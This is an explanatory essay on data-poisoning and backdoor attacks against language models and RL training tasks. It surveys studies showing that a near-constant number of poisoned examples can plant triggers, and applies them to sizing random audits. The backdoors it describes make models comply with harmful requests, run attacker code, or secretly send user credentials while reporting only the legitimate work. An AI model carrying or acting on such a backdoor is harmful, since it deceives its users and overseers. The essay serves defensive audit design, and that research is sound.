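# Near-constant poison counts and the share of reinforcement-learning tasks an audit must sample

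## Backdoors, poisoned training tasks and random audits

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants chosen examples in a machine-learning model's training data, and the developer's own training run teaches the model to behave differently as a result. Some poisoning affects everyone who uses the model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made language models favour one product over another for all users. A backdoor, by contrast, is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase.

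Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. Standard evaluations can miss a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger sees an ordinary English-language model. The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the model switches to German on 270 of 300 test prompts that contain the trigger, the rate is 90%.

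That figure means little without a baseline. An English model hardly ever switches to German unprompted, but a model may well comply with a harmful request occasionally without any poisoning. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes models comply with such requests, and measured success rates between 9% and about 25% on five unpoisoned models.

An attacker can poison a model at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish a page. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers. At both stages, attackers can write the exact text they want the model to produce. They can't do this in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive.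 Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker there has to manipulate the prompts or the rewards.

### One step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule or program, rather than a learned model of human preference, gives the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining, introduced the name. It used 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions that set a checkable constraint on the reply. The verifier, the program that decides whether an answer is correct, gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for any other. A task is one problem together with the check that scores the answer, and a rollout is one attempt by the model at a task, recorded in full.

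*ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic training step. The training software draws a task and presents it to the model. The model produces several rollouts, which differ because its word choice is partly random. The verifier scores each rollout 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

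What counts as well scored depends on the company. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the software compares each rollout with the others for the same task. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing rollouts more likely and the failing ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts for each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a learned reward model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems now use GRPO. *Tulu 3*, however, used an older algorithm in which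 a second network estimates the expected reward.

Under the group comparison, the model learns nothing from a task, poisoned or clean, if every rollout passes or every one fails, because all the advantages are then zero. Barber and Denain interviewed people in the business of building training tasks in a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. An attacker presumably faces the same limit, because the behaviour that a poisoned task rewards has to appear in some rollouts before training can reinforce it.

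The model also gets many chances to learn from a single task. Guo and colleagues ran eight rollouts per task and went through the training set five times, so the model made 40 scored attempts at each task. Poison counts in RLVR are numbers of tasks rather than attempts, so they are not directly comparable to counts of web pages that a model reads once during pretraining.

### What an attacker can alter, and who has access

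The prompt is the simplest part of a task to attack. In Guo and colleagues' threat model, the attacker adds tasks whose prompts contain the trigger to the clean ones and leaves the verifier unchanged. An attacker with deeper access could alter the verifier to reward the wrong behaviour when the trigger is present.

A third target is the environment, the software setting that produces and scores tasks. Barber and Denain describe it as the actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a copy of a shopping website. A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. A hundred poisoned tasks could therefore be spread across a hundred environments or all be in one. If they are all in one, a reviewer who finds the first has also found the environment that contains the rest.

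Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Malice in Agentland*, treat poisoned environments, poisoned fine-tuning data and base models that already contain a backdoor as separate routes of attack. They fine-tuned agents, which are models that act through software tools, on interaction data. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Even a thorough review of training tasks cannot find a backdoor that was already in the base model.

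Much of the training material comes from outside the laboratories. Barber and Denain list specialised start-ups, older data suppliers that staff projects with contractors, and software companies that help build environments around their own products. Most of their interviewees who gave a price put a task at $200 to $2,000, and several said quality control was the hard part of growing. A supplier could plant poison, and so could a single contractor working for an honest supplier. Laboratories also build environments in-house, where an employee could do the same. Poison can also come from public datasets. Guo and colleagues call it a common scenario for attackers to upload a compromised dataset that practitioners then download.

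*Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes another, less obvious way to poison training. Developers sometimes train a new agent against ready-made third-party agents, and a malicious one can corrupt the training data through its behavior alone in the shared environment.

All of these are demonstrations by researchers, and they are little evidence of how often anyone would try. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of attacking fine-tuning data less than that of planting text on the web.

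Developers have reason to inspect their environments even if nobody is attacking them. In a 2026 post on cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. Poisoned tasks are harder for a reviewer to catch than these accidental flaws, because whoever made them wanted them to pass inspection.

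### A random audit

The simplest inspection is a spot check. The auditor draws tasks at random, without replacement, from the complete list and reviews the prompt, the verifier and any environment for each. The remaining tasks go into training unread.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | training-set size: all tasks, clean and poisoned | 20,000 |
| *K* | poison count: the number of poisoned tasks among them | 100 |
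| *p* | poison fraction, *K* / *N* | 0.5% |
| *m* | number of tasks the auditor reviews | 600 |
| *f* | audit share, *m* / *N* | 3% |
| δ | allowed miss probability: the risk the auditor accepts of finding no poison although *K* poisoned tasks are present | 5% |

For pretraining and fine-tuning the same letters count documents or examples in place of tasks.

Random selection matters because the attacker may know the auditor's habits. If reviewers always read the newest deliveries, or the tasks from unfamiliar suppliers, a careful attacker puts the poison elsewhere. When every set of *m* tasks is equally likely to be chosen, no position in the list is safer than another. The chance that the sample includes poison then depends only on *N*, *K* and *m*, and can be calculated with a standard formula for sampling without replacement.

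In practice the auditor does not know *K*, so they must choose a design count, the poison count that the audit is sized to detect. The most natural basis for this choice is experiments on how much poison an attack requires. Reviewers may also miss a poisoned task that the audit draws. The reviewer sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that a reviewer who looks at a poisoned task recognises it, and it may be far below 1 for well-disguised poison.

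### A fixed fraction or a fixed number

The right design count for a larger training set depends on what a successful attack needs. If the attacker needs a fixed fraction of the data, the smallest poison count that works rises in proportion to *N*, so an attack that takes 100 poisoned tasks in a set of 20,000 takes 10,000 in a set of 2 million. If the attacker needs a fixed number of examples, the same 100 tasks would still be enough in the set of 2 million, where they make up 0.005% of the total. The number needed could also fall between these, growing more slowly than the training set.

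Earlier work on pretraining mostly assumed that poison should be measured as a fraction of the data. In the standard example, Zhang and colleagues let an attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens in every trillion, and trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. They tried four attacks, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, repeat its private prompt, comply with harmful requests, or change its product preferences and factual beliefs. All but the harmful-requests attack had a measurable effect that survived the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. Zhang and colleagues then cut the poisoned fraction for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps, and it still worked at 0.001%.

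It was reasonable to measure what an attacker could reach as a percentage of the dataset. Earlier research had estimated that someone could tamper with at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before one of the site's regular snapshots, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset that Zhang and colleagues had in mind. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.27% of the dataset, well above the budget of 0.1%.

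Souly and colleagues observe that papers on fine-tuning attacks, like those on pretraining, often report the ratio of poison rather than the count, and that none of the fine-tuning papers they reviewed had examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. In a 2025 presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev also used a percentage, putting the poison needed to induce failures at about 0.001% of the data. *Fox in the Henhouse* uses a percentage, 3%, as its headline figure too.

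If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, the amount of poison needed would grow with the training set. A common rule of thumb gives a model 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 12 million. For 13 billion parameters, the same share is 260 million tokens. With a trillion training tokens, the attacker would have to plant a billion, or about 600,000 documents at the average length of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Few people could place that much text unnoticed. Adding clean data would therefore protect the developer with no further effort, and the largest models would be the safest.

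We cannot tell from Zhang and colleagues' experiments whether this is so, because they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that dataset is always one million tokens. Separating the two assumptions requires varying the amount of clean data while holding the poison count fixed. Souly and colleagues did this and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

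## Experiments that varied the poison count and the amount of clean data

The idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples might be enough predates work on language models. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn from captioned photographs. These models convert each picture and caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves the embedding of a picture closer to that of its caption. Other software can then classify a new picture by finding the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The trigger was a small patch laid over a picture, and the backdoor made the model treat any picture with the patch as whatever object the attacker chose.

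Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned image-caption pairs fixed and varied the size of the training set from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size, although the poison fraction fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it was as strong as with 300 until the training set reached a million pairs, and weaker at two and three million. They inferred that once the number of poisoned pairs passes a threshold, adding clean data does not weaken the attack.

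The results for 75 poisoned pairs call for caution about every later experiment of this kind. As the training set grew twentyfold, from 50,000 to a million pairs, the effect of 75 poisoned pairs looked as constant as that of 300. Anyone who had stopped at a million might have concluded that 75 poisoned pairs work in a training set of any size.

Measuring attack success rates for these comparisons would have taken too many training runs. Carlini and Terzis instead measured how much more similar the embeddings of two patched pictures were than those of two ordinary pictures, scaled by the normal variation, and trained eight models for each point. They had found that this similarity predicts whether the model will put two pictures in the same class. They measured success directly for a related attack that has no trigger and changes how the model classifies one particular picture. Three poisoned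 pairs among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million, in a different collection of photographs, succeeded 20% of the time. The success rate fell even though the poison and the data both increased fivefold, but the two collections differ in more than size.

### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, and trained the two smaller sizes again on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and data amount, with training sets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations with three random seeds, making 72 models in total.

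The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, an attack that Zhang and colleagues had used earlier. This attack is useful for experiments because its effect is visible during pretraining. The effect of a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is not visible then, because the model has not yet learned to refuse such requests.

To detect gibberish automatically, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *T* tokens it is

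perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *P*(token | the tokens before it) ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low and a string of random tokens scores very high. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with the trigger and without it, and compared the average perplexity per token. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had noticeably deteriorated by that point.

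With 250 or 500 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, so they total 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, and the backdoor affected them just as badly.

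The three poison counts tested show only that the smallest number that works lies somewhere between 100 and 250. That number could have differed by a factor of two between the smallest and largest models without changing any of these final results. Comparing the models during training is more precise. The poisoned documents were scattered randomly through the data, so a model that was 40% of the way through training had trained on about 40% of them, whatever its size. If the larger training sets had required noticeably more poison, their backdoors would have appeared later in training. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors appeared at similar stages, and with 500 documents the results for all sizes overlapped throughout.

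A rise in average perplexity, however, does not measure the share of test passages on which the model broke down, as an attack success rate would. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want from a model, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison.

### Larger models are easier to poison

In most of these runs the model and the clean data grew together, so two effects could have cancelled out. Extra clean data might dilute the poison somewhat, but there is good evidence that it takes less poison to affect a larger model.

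Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether texts containing a chosen phrase were positive or negative. Among models from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the larger ones were substantially more susceptible, and the 3-billion-parameter model had more than twice the error rate of the smallest. Carlini and Terzis had found a similar pattern in image models. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

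Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used poisoned data to remove the model's safety training, introduce political bias, or plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only under a set condition. In most series, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour, but Google's Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. Higher poisoning rates generally did more damage, but Bowen and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect of model size fades at lower rates. This is relevant here because a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a lower share of the data as the training set grows.

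In the most recent study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack worked on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts, which favors the attacker. With a different kind of trigger, the same amount of poison worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

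Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate step by step to 0.0005%, and the largest model still sometimes ran the program. In 100 billion tokens, that rate amounts to 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. But these runs, like those of Zhang and colleagues, kept the amount of data fixed, so they cannot show whether adding clean data dilutes the poison's effect.

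Which effect is responsible matters little to a developer who scales up the model and its data together, because 250 documents were enough at every step, but it matters to someone who trains one model on more and more data, as a laboratory might do with reinforcement-learning tasks. Souly and colleagues accept that larger models may be making up for a small amount of dilution. Their pretraining runs on half and double the usual data provide direct evidence on this, because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well across that range, but the range is narrow, and they tested it only for the two smaller models.

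### More clean data around the same model

To test a wider range of mixtures without running a full pretraining, Souly and colleagues resumed training from a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its original training. They planted the backdoor that switches from English to German, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. At the lowest rate, the model trained on about 50 times as much clean text per poisoned example as at the highest. Even so, runs whose training had included the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate, whatever the mixture. The density of poisoned examples within each batch had a smaller effect than their total number.

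In another test, they took copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and trained each one on only poisoned batches. All three had a high attack success rate after about four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, but the model had only about four updates to learn from them. Poison counts from different training schedules are therefore not interchangeable. This test also measures something slightly different, because the clean data came before the poison instead of being mixed with it.

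The supervised fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They mixed between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary instruction examples with varying numbers of poisoned ones, shuffled them and trained for a single pass, repeating each combination five times. The attack's success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples but hardly changed when the amount of clean data increased a hundredfold. The models mostly still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

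This experiment is the paper's cleanest test of dilution, because the model stayed the same throughout. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Only the amount of ordinary instruction data increased. The experiment therefore shows that a large amount of unrelated data does little to dilute a backdoor, but it did not test the effect of 100,000 additional refusals.

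Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took more poisoned examples to make this model comply with harmful requests than it took for Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. They also planted the English-to-German backdoor in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

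Most points at the two smaller sizes rest on two runs and most at the largest size on one, so the required count could still have grown somewhat within the range from 50 to 90. If the true requirement was 50 examples in the set of 1,000 and 90 in the set of 100,000, it rose by a factor of 1.8 while the data grew by a factor of 100, which corresponds to growth with roughly the 0.13th power of the training-set size. If that continued, a set of 10 million would need about 160. The results cannot distinguish a constant count from one that grows slowly, but they rule out a fixed fraction, which would have required a hundredfold increase, and growth with the square root of the data, which would have required a tenfold one.

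### What the fitted equations imply

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tried to express these results as formulas. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of basic mathematical operations for an expression that fits the data. Among those whose average error was below 0.01, they chose the simplest that contained the success rate, the poison count and the training-set size. For the Llama experiments the result was

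attack success rate = 0.86 × *N*^(−(0.86^*K*)),

where *N* is the training-set size and *K* the poison count. As *K* increases, 0.86^*K* shrinks towards zero, the whole power of *N* approaches 1, and the success rate climbs towards 0.86.

To find how many poisoned examples give 80% success, set the left side to 0.80 and divide by 0.86. The power of *N* must then equal 0.930. Taking logarithms gives

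0.86^*K* × ln *N* = 0.0723.

For *N* = 10,000, ln *N* is 9.21, so 0.86^*K* has to be 0.00785, and *K* comes out at about 32. For *N* = 1,000,000, ln *N* is 13.8 and *K* is about 35. Solving for *K* in general gives

*K* ≈ 17.4 + 6.63 × ln(ln *N*).

The count grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training-set size. Squaring the training-set size, for example from a thousand examples to a million, adds between four and five poisoned examples. The table compares this with what an attacker would need if the requirement were a fixed fraction of the data, starting from the same 30 poisoned examples in 1,000. The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 100,000 clean examples.

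| Training-set size | Llama equation, 80% success | GPT-3.5 equation, 80% success | Fixed fraction of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 35 | 39 | 30,000 |

The GPT-3.5 column comes from the equation printed for the language-switching backdoor,

attack success rate = (2/*N*)^(0.9^*K*),

and it does not agree with the experiment. The equation gives 80% success at about 35 poisoned examples when *N* is 10,000, but the measured figure was between 50 and 90. Rounding is a possible explanation. The base appears in print with a single decimal, and anything from 0.85 to 0.95 would round to 0.9. At *N* = 10,000, these two values give 22 and 71 poisoned examples. The printed equation is therefore no use for reading off a count, although every value in that range gives the same slow growth with *N*.

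The Llama equation is also flawed. Its predicted success rate can never exceed 86%, so it can't be used to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to reach 90%. Yet one of the Llama models, fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with harmful requests 96% of the time when the trigger was present.

For Pythia, the fitted equation does not contain *N* at all:

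attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^*K*).

Souly and colleagues define *K* here as the number of poisoned samples, but the equation reaches 80% when *K* is only 3.2. That matches the experiment with wholly poisoned batches, where about four batches were enough, so *K* presumably counts batches.

Souly and colleagues describe these formulas as trends rather than laws. They note that many different functions fit equally well within the range they studied, that adding or leaving out a few data points can produce a different equation, and that the result depends on which operations the search program may use. The double logarithm itself therefore deserves little weight, but the measurements support the weaker claim that going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

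### Two further tests in fine-tuning

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, later also varied the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. The backdoor again made the models comply with harmful requests, but the poisoned examples contained no harmful answers for a content filter to find. The attack's success rate rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off, reaching as much as 80%. This threshold was much the same for both models and across training-set sizes.

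The similar threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters is a little surprising, given how much model size mattered in Bowen and colleagues' results. A test that looks for the point where success levels off may be less sensitive to differences in model size. Tan and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which learned to give the agreeing reply it was trained to give but usually produced nothing harmful after it. So 50 poisoned examples may be enough to install a response to the trigger, while the harm that follows depends on the model's earlier safety training.

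The second test involved a more elaborate behaviour, and the threshold was much higher. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to fine-tune agents that carry out software tasks by issuing commands. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. When the trigger is present, the agent does what the user asked but also sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentions only the legitimate work.

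Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181 in 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent sent the credentials in at least 90% of triggered conversations. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction of the data.

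Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in the random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Such a threshold is best understood as a range of poison counts over which the attack becomes likely to succeed. An auditor who samples only enough data to detect 1,000 poisoned examples could still miss a set of 800 that happens to work.

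The result is good evidence against the fixed-fraction view, since a poison share of nearly 50% failed when the count was too low. It is weaker evidence that the required count stays constant in large training sets. The clean data varied only fourfold, and even with the most clean data, 1,000 poisoned examples were about 24% of the total. If the required count grew with the fourth root of the clean data, it would have risen by about 40% over this range, and variation between seeds could easily hide that. Over a hundredfold range, it would more than triple. Nobody has yet tried to install this backdoor with 1,000 poisoned conversations among 100,000 clean ones.

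Clean data did have one clear effect, which was to help the attacker by making poisoned agents less likely to send the credentials without the trigger. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 produced agents that sent the credentials in at most 2% of ordinary conversations. Where poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 runs did. The agents from the other 20 had learned the malicious command without learning to wait for the trigger, which would make them easy to catch. Clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones in any realistic training set, so an attacker would seldom face this problem.

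### Counts from a single training set

Several other studies report a poison count but don't compare different amounts of clean data. They show how little poison an attack can need in a particular setting, but not whether the same number would be enough in a larger training set.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments. Lelle fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a security filter that labels incoming prompts as safe or malicious, and planted a backdoor that makes it label malicious prompts as safe. He tested every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, with three seeds for each, and kept the same 546 clean examples throughout. The backdoor's average success rate was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 73% with 20 and 92% with 23. Between 18 and 22 poisoned examples, the success rate depended strongly on which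 examples he happened to poison.

The number of poisoned examples needed also changed with factors other than the amount of clean data. A 7-billion-parameter model needed no more than 15. With 25 examples, the small model had a success rate of 79% for a longer trigger made of common words, compared with 100% for the original trigger. When Lelle halved the capacity of the LoRA weights, 25 examples gave a success rate of 53%. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 in all, so the model saw each example five or six times. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, the model saw each poisoned example once.

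*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack triggered by the length of the input rather than its wording, so a long conversation can set it off even if no one types anything unusual. Limited poisoning is enough to plant the backdoor, which can make the model leak its private instructions, among other behaviours. A reviewer checking the poisoned examples would have no odd phrase to look for.

The lowest reported count is ten malicious examples, from a demonstration in July 2026. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, reports that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear trained an open-weight model on those examples for less than $100 and got it to execute remote code. This suggests that very small numbers can work when the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process. But a second-hand account of one demonstration is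 much weaker evidence than a series of controlled runs, and alone it would be an unwise basis for sizing an audit.

### Poison counts by attack and setting

The number of poisoned examples varies about a hundredfold across these studies, from ten to about a thousand. But within the GPT-3.5 experiments, a hundredfold change in clean data changed the number needed by less than a factor of two. The number an attacker needs seems to depend far more on the behaviour, the trigger, the model and the training method than on the amount of clean data. The figure of 250 documents comes from one pretraining attack, and there is no reason to expect the same number in other settings.

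The last column of the table shows which experiments test whether the poison count is constant and which only report a count. Success rates are not directly comparable between rows because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Training and planted behaviour | Poison count | Result at that count | Range of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Image-caption training; misclassifies pictures that carry a patch | 300 (75 weakens above 1 million pairs) | Steady effect on embeddings | 60-fold |
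| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600M to 13B parameters; gibberish | 250 (100 fails) | Perplexity rises by more than 200 | 43-fold, mostly together with model size |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Llama 8B; complies with harmful requests | About 30 to 34, from the fitted equation | 80% | 100-fold |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo; switches to German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% | 100-fold |
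| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Llama 1B and 8B; complies with harmful requests | About 50 | Levels off, at up to about 80% | 10-fold |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B agent; sends credentials to the attacker | About 1,000 (none below 750) | At least 90% in many runs | 4-fold |
| Wan and colleagues | Instruction tuning, 770M to 11B parameters; misjudges sentiment | 100 | Stronger in larger models | Not varied |
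| Lelle | LoRA fine-tuning, 1.5B security filter; passes malicious prompts | 23 | 92% | Not varied |
| ThreatCluster, on Paxton-Fear | Fine-tuning, open-weight model; executes remote code | 10 | One demonstration | No comparison |

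## Why clean data barely dilutes a backdoor, and when it does

Extra clean data probably does so little to weaken a backdoor because clean examples do not contain the trigger. They teach the model nothing about how to respond to it, so they rarely undo what the poisoned examples taught. Souly and colleagues propose part of this hypothesis to explain one of their results and leave it for others to investigate. Some of their other results fit it well, but a few suggest that clean data matters more than the hypothesis implies.

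### How a few examples can leave a lasting change

Training software groups examples into batches and changes the model's parameters once per batch. In the simplest version, each update is

new parameters = old parameters − (η / *B*) × Σ *g*ᵢ,

where *B* is the number of examples in the batch, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and *g*ᵢ is the gradient for example *i*, the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest.

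One poisoned example in a batch of 32 contributes one thirty-second of the update, whether the training set holds a thousand examples or a million. Over a single pass through the data, the *K* poisoned examples together contribute η/*B* times the sum of their gradients, where η is the learning rate and *B* is the batch size. The training-set size *N* does not appear in that expression. Extra clean data puts more updates between the poisoned ones but does not make the poisoned ones smaller.

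Those extra updates from clean examples can weaken the backdoor only if they change how the model responds to the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary text never contains, clean examples should barely affect the parameters that respond to it. The backdoor also does not increase the model's error on clean text, so a large network can fit both clean and poisoned data.

Real training is more complicated than this. Common optimisers rescale each update, the learning rate usually falls over time, and even a very odd phrase shares parameters with ordinary words. Clean data therefore interferes with the backdoor at least a little, and the interference could add up as the training set grows.

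### What the theory predicts

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker has never seen any of the clean data. The example has to be strong, meaning that its list of input numbers has to be large. For a linear classifier, a strength *r* is enough if

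*r* > ½ × ( *N*τ*R* + √(*N*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*) ).

Here *R* is the largest size of any clean example, τ is the greatest overlap in direction between the poisoned example and a clean one, and *C* is the weight training gives to errors relative to keeping the parameters small. The poisoned example raises the model's score for the attacker's label by *C r*², while the clean examples can lower it by at most *C N*τ*R r*. The backdoor takes hold if the difference is at least 1, and solving that condition for *r* gives the formula.

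If there is no overlap, τ is zero and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, which does not depend on *N*. With any fixed overlap, the required strength eventually grows in proportion to *N*. So in this model clean data dilutes the poison only to the extent that it resembles the poison. The formula describes a worst case, and much weaker examples achieved 100% success on standard image, text and tabular datasets. But an attacker who writes documents can't simply make one of them a thousand times stronger, so the result does not mean that one document could poison a language model.

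Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different explanation. They analysed a small classifier trained on data in which an attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction *p* of one class's examples and changes their labels. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the strength needed grows as *p*^(−1/2). If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, it grows only as *p*^(−1/4). When the poison count stays the same and the training set grows a hundredfold, the trigger must be ten times stronger with fixed features and about 3.2 times stronger with adaptive ones.

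Seddik and Seddik call this the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant poison count, but it explains only part of that finding. In their model, success depends on *p* × α⁴, so an attacker who cannot strengthen the trigger still needs to poison a fixed fraction of the data. This is probably because their clean examples vary randomly along the trigger's direction, so each contains a little of the trigger. They also analyse the model that best fits the whole dataset, whereas a language model may go through its data only once. Their experiments used poison fractions of 1% or more, far higher than those in the pretraining studies.

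Both theories suggest that clean data barely weakens a backdoor whose trigger is absent from ordinary inputs, and weakens it more when the trigger resembles them. Neither shows how much triggers and ordinary inputs overlap inside a language model, so testing the hypothesis requires experiments.

### Batch density and learning rate

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch from English to German and varied how they packed the poison into batches. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. At a given percentage, the spacing made no difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The clean batches in between did not noticeably weaken the backdoor, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

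When a larger share of each batch was poisoned, the attack required more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If half of a 1,024-example batch is poisoned, 512 poisoned examples contribute to a single update. If only 10% of each batch is poisoned, the same number of examples covers about five updates, each starting from where the previous one ended.

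The number of poisoned updates and the amount of poison in each both seem to matter, though, because the denser batches also needed slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues expect the amount per update to be unimportant in realistic attacks, where a batch would rarely contain many poisoned examples.

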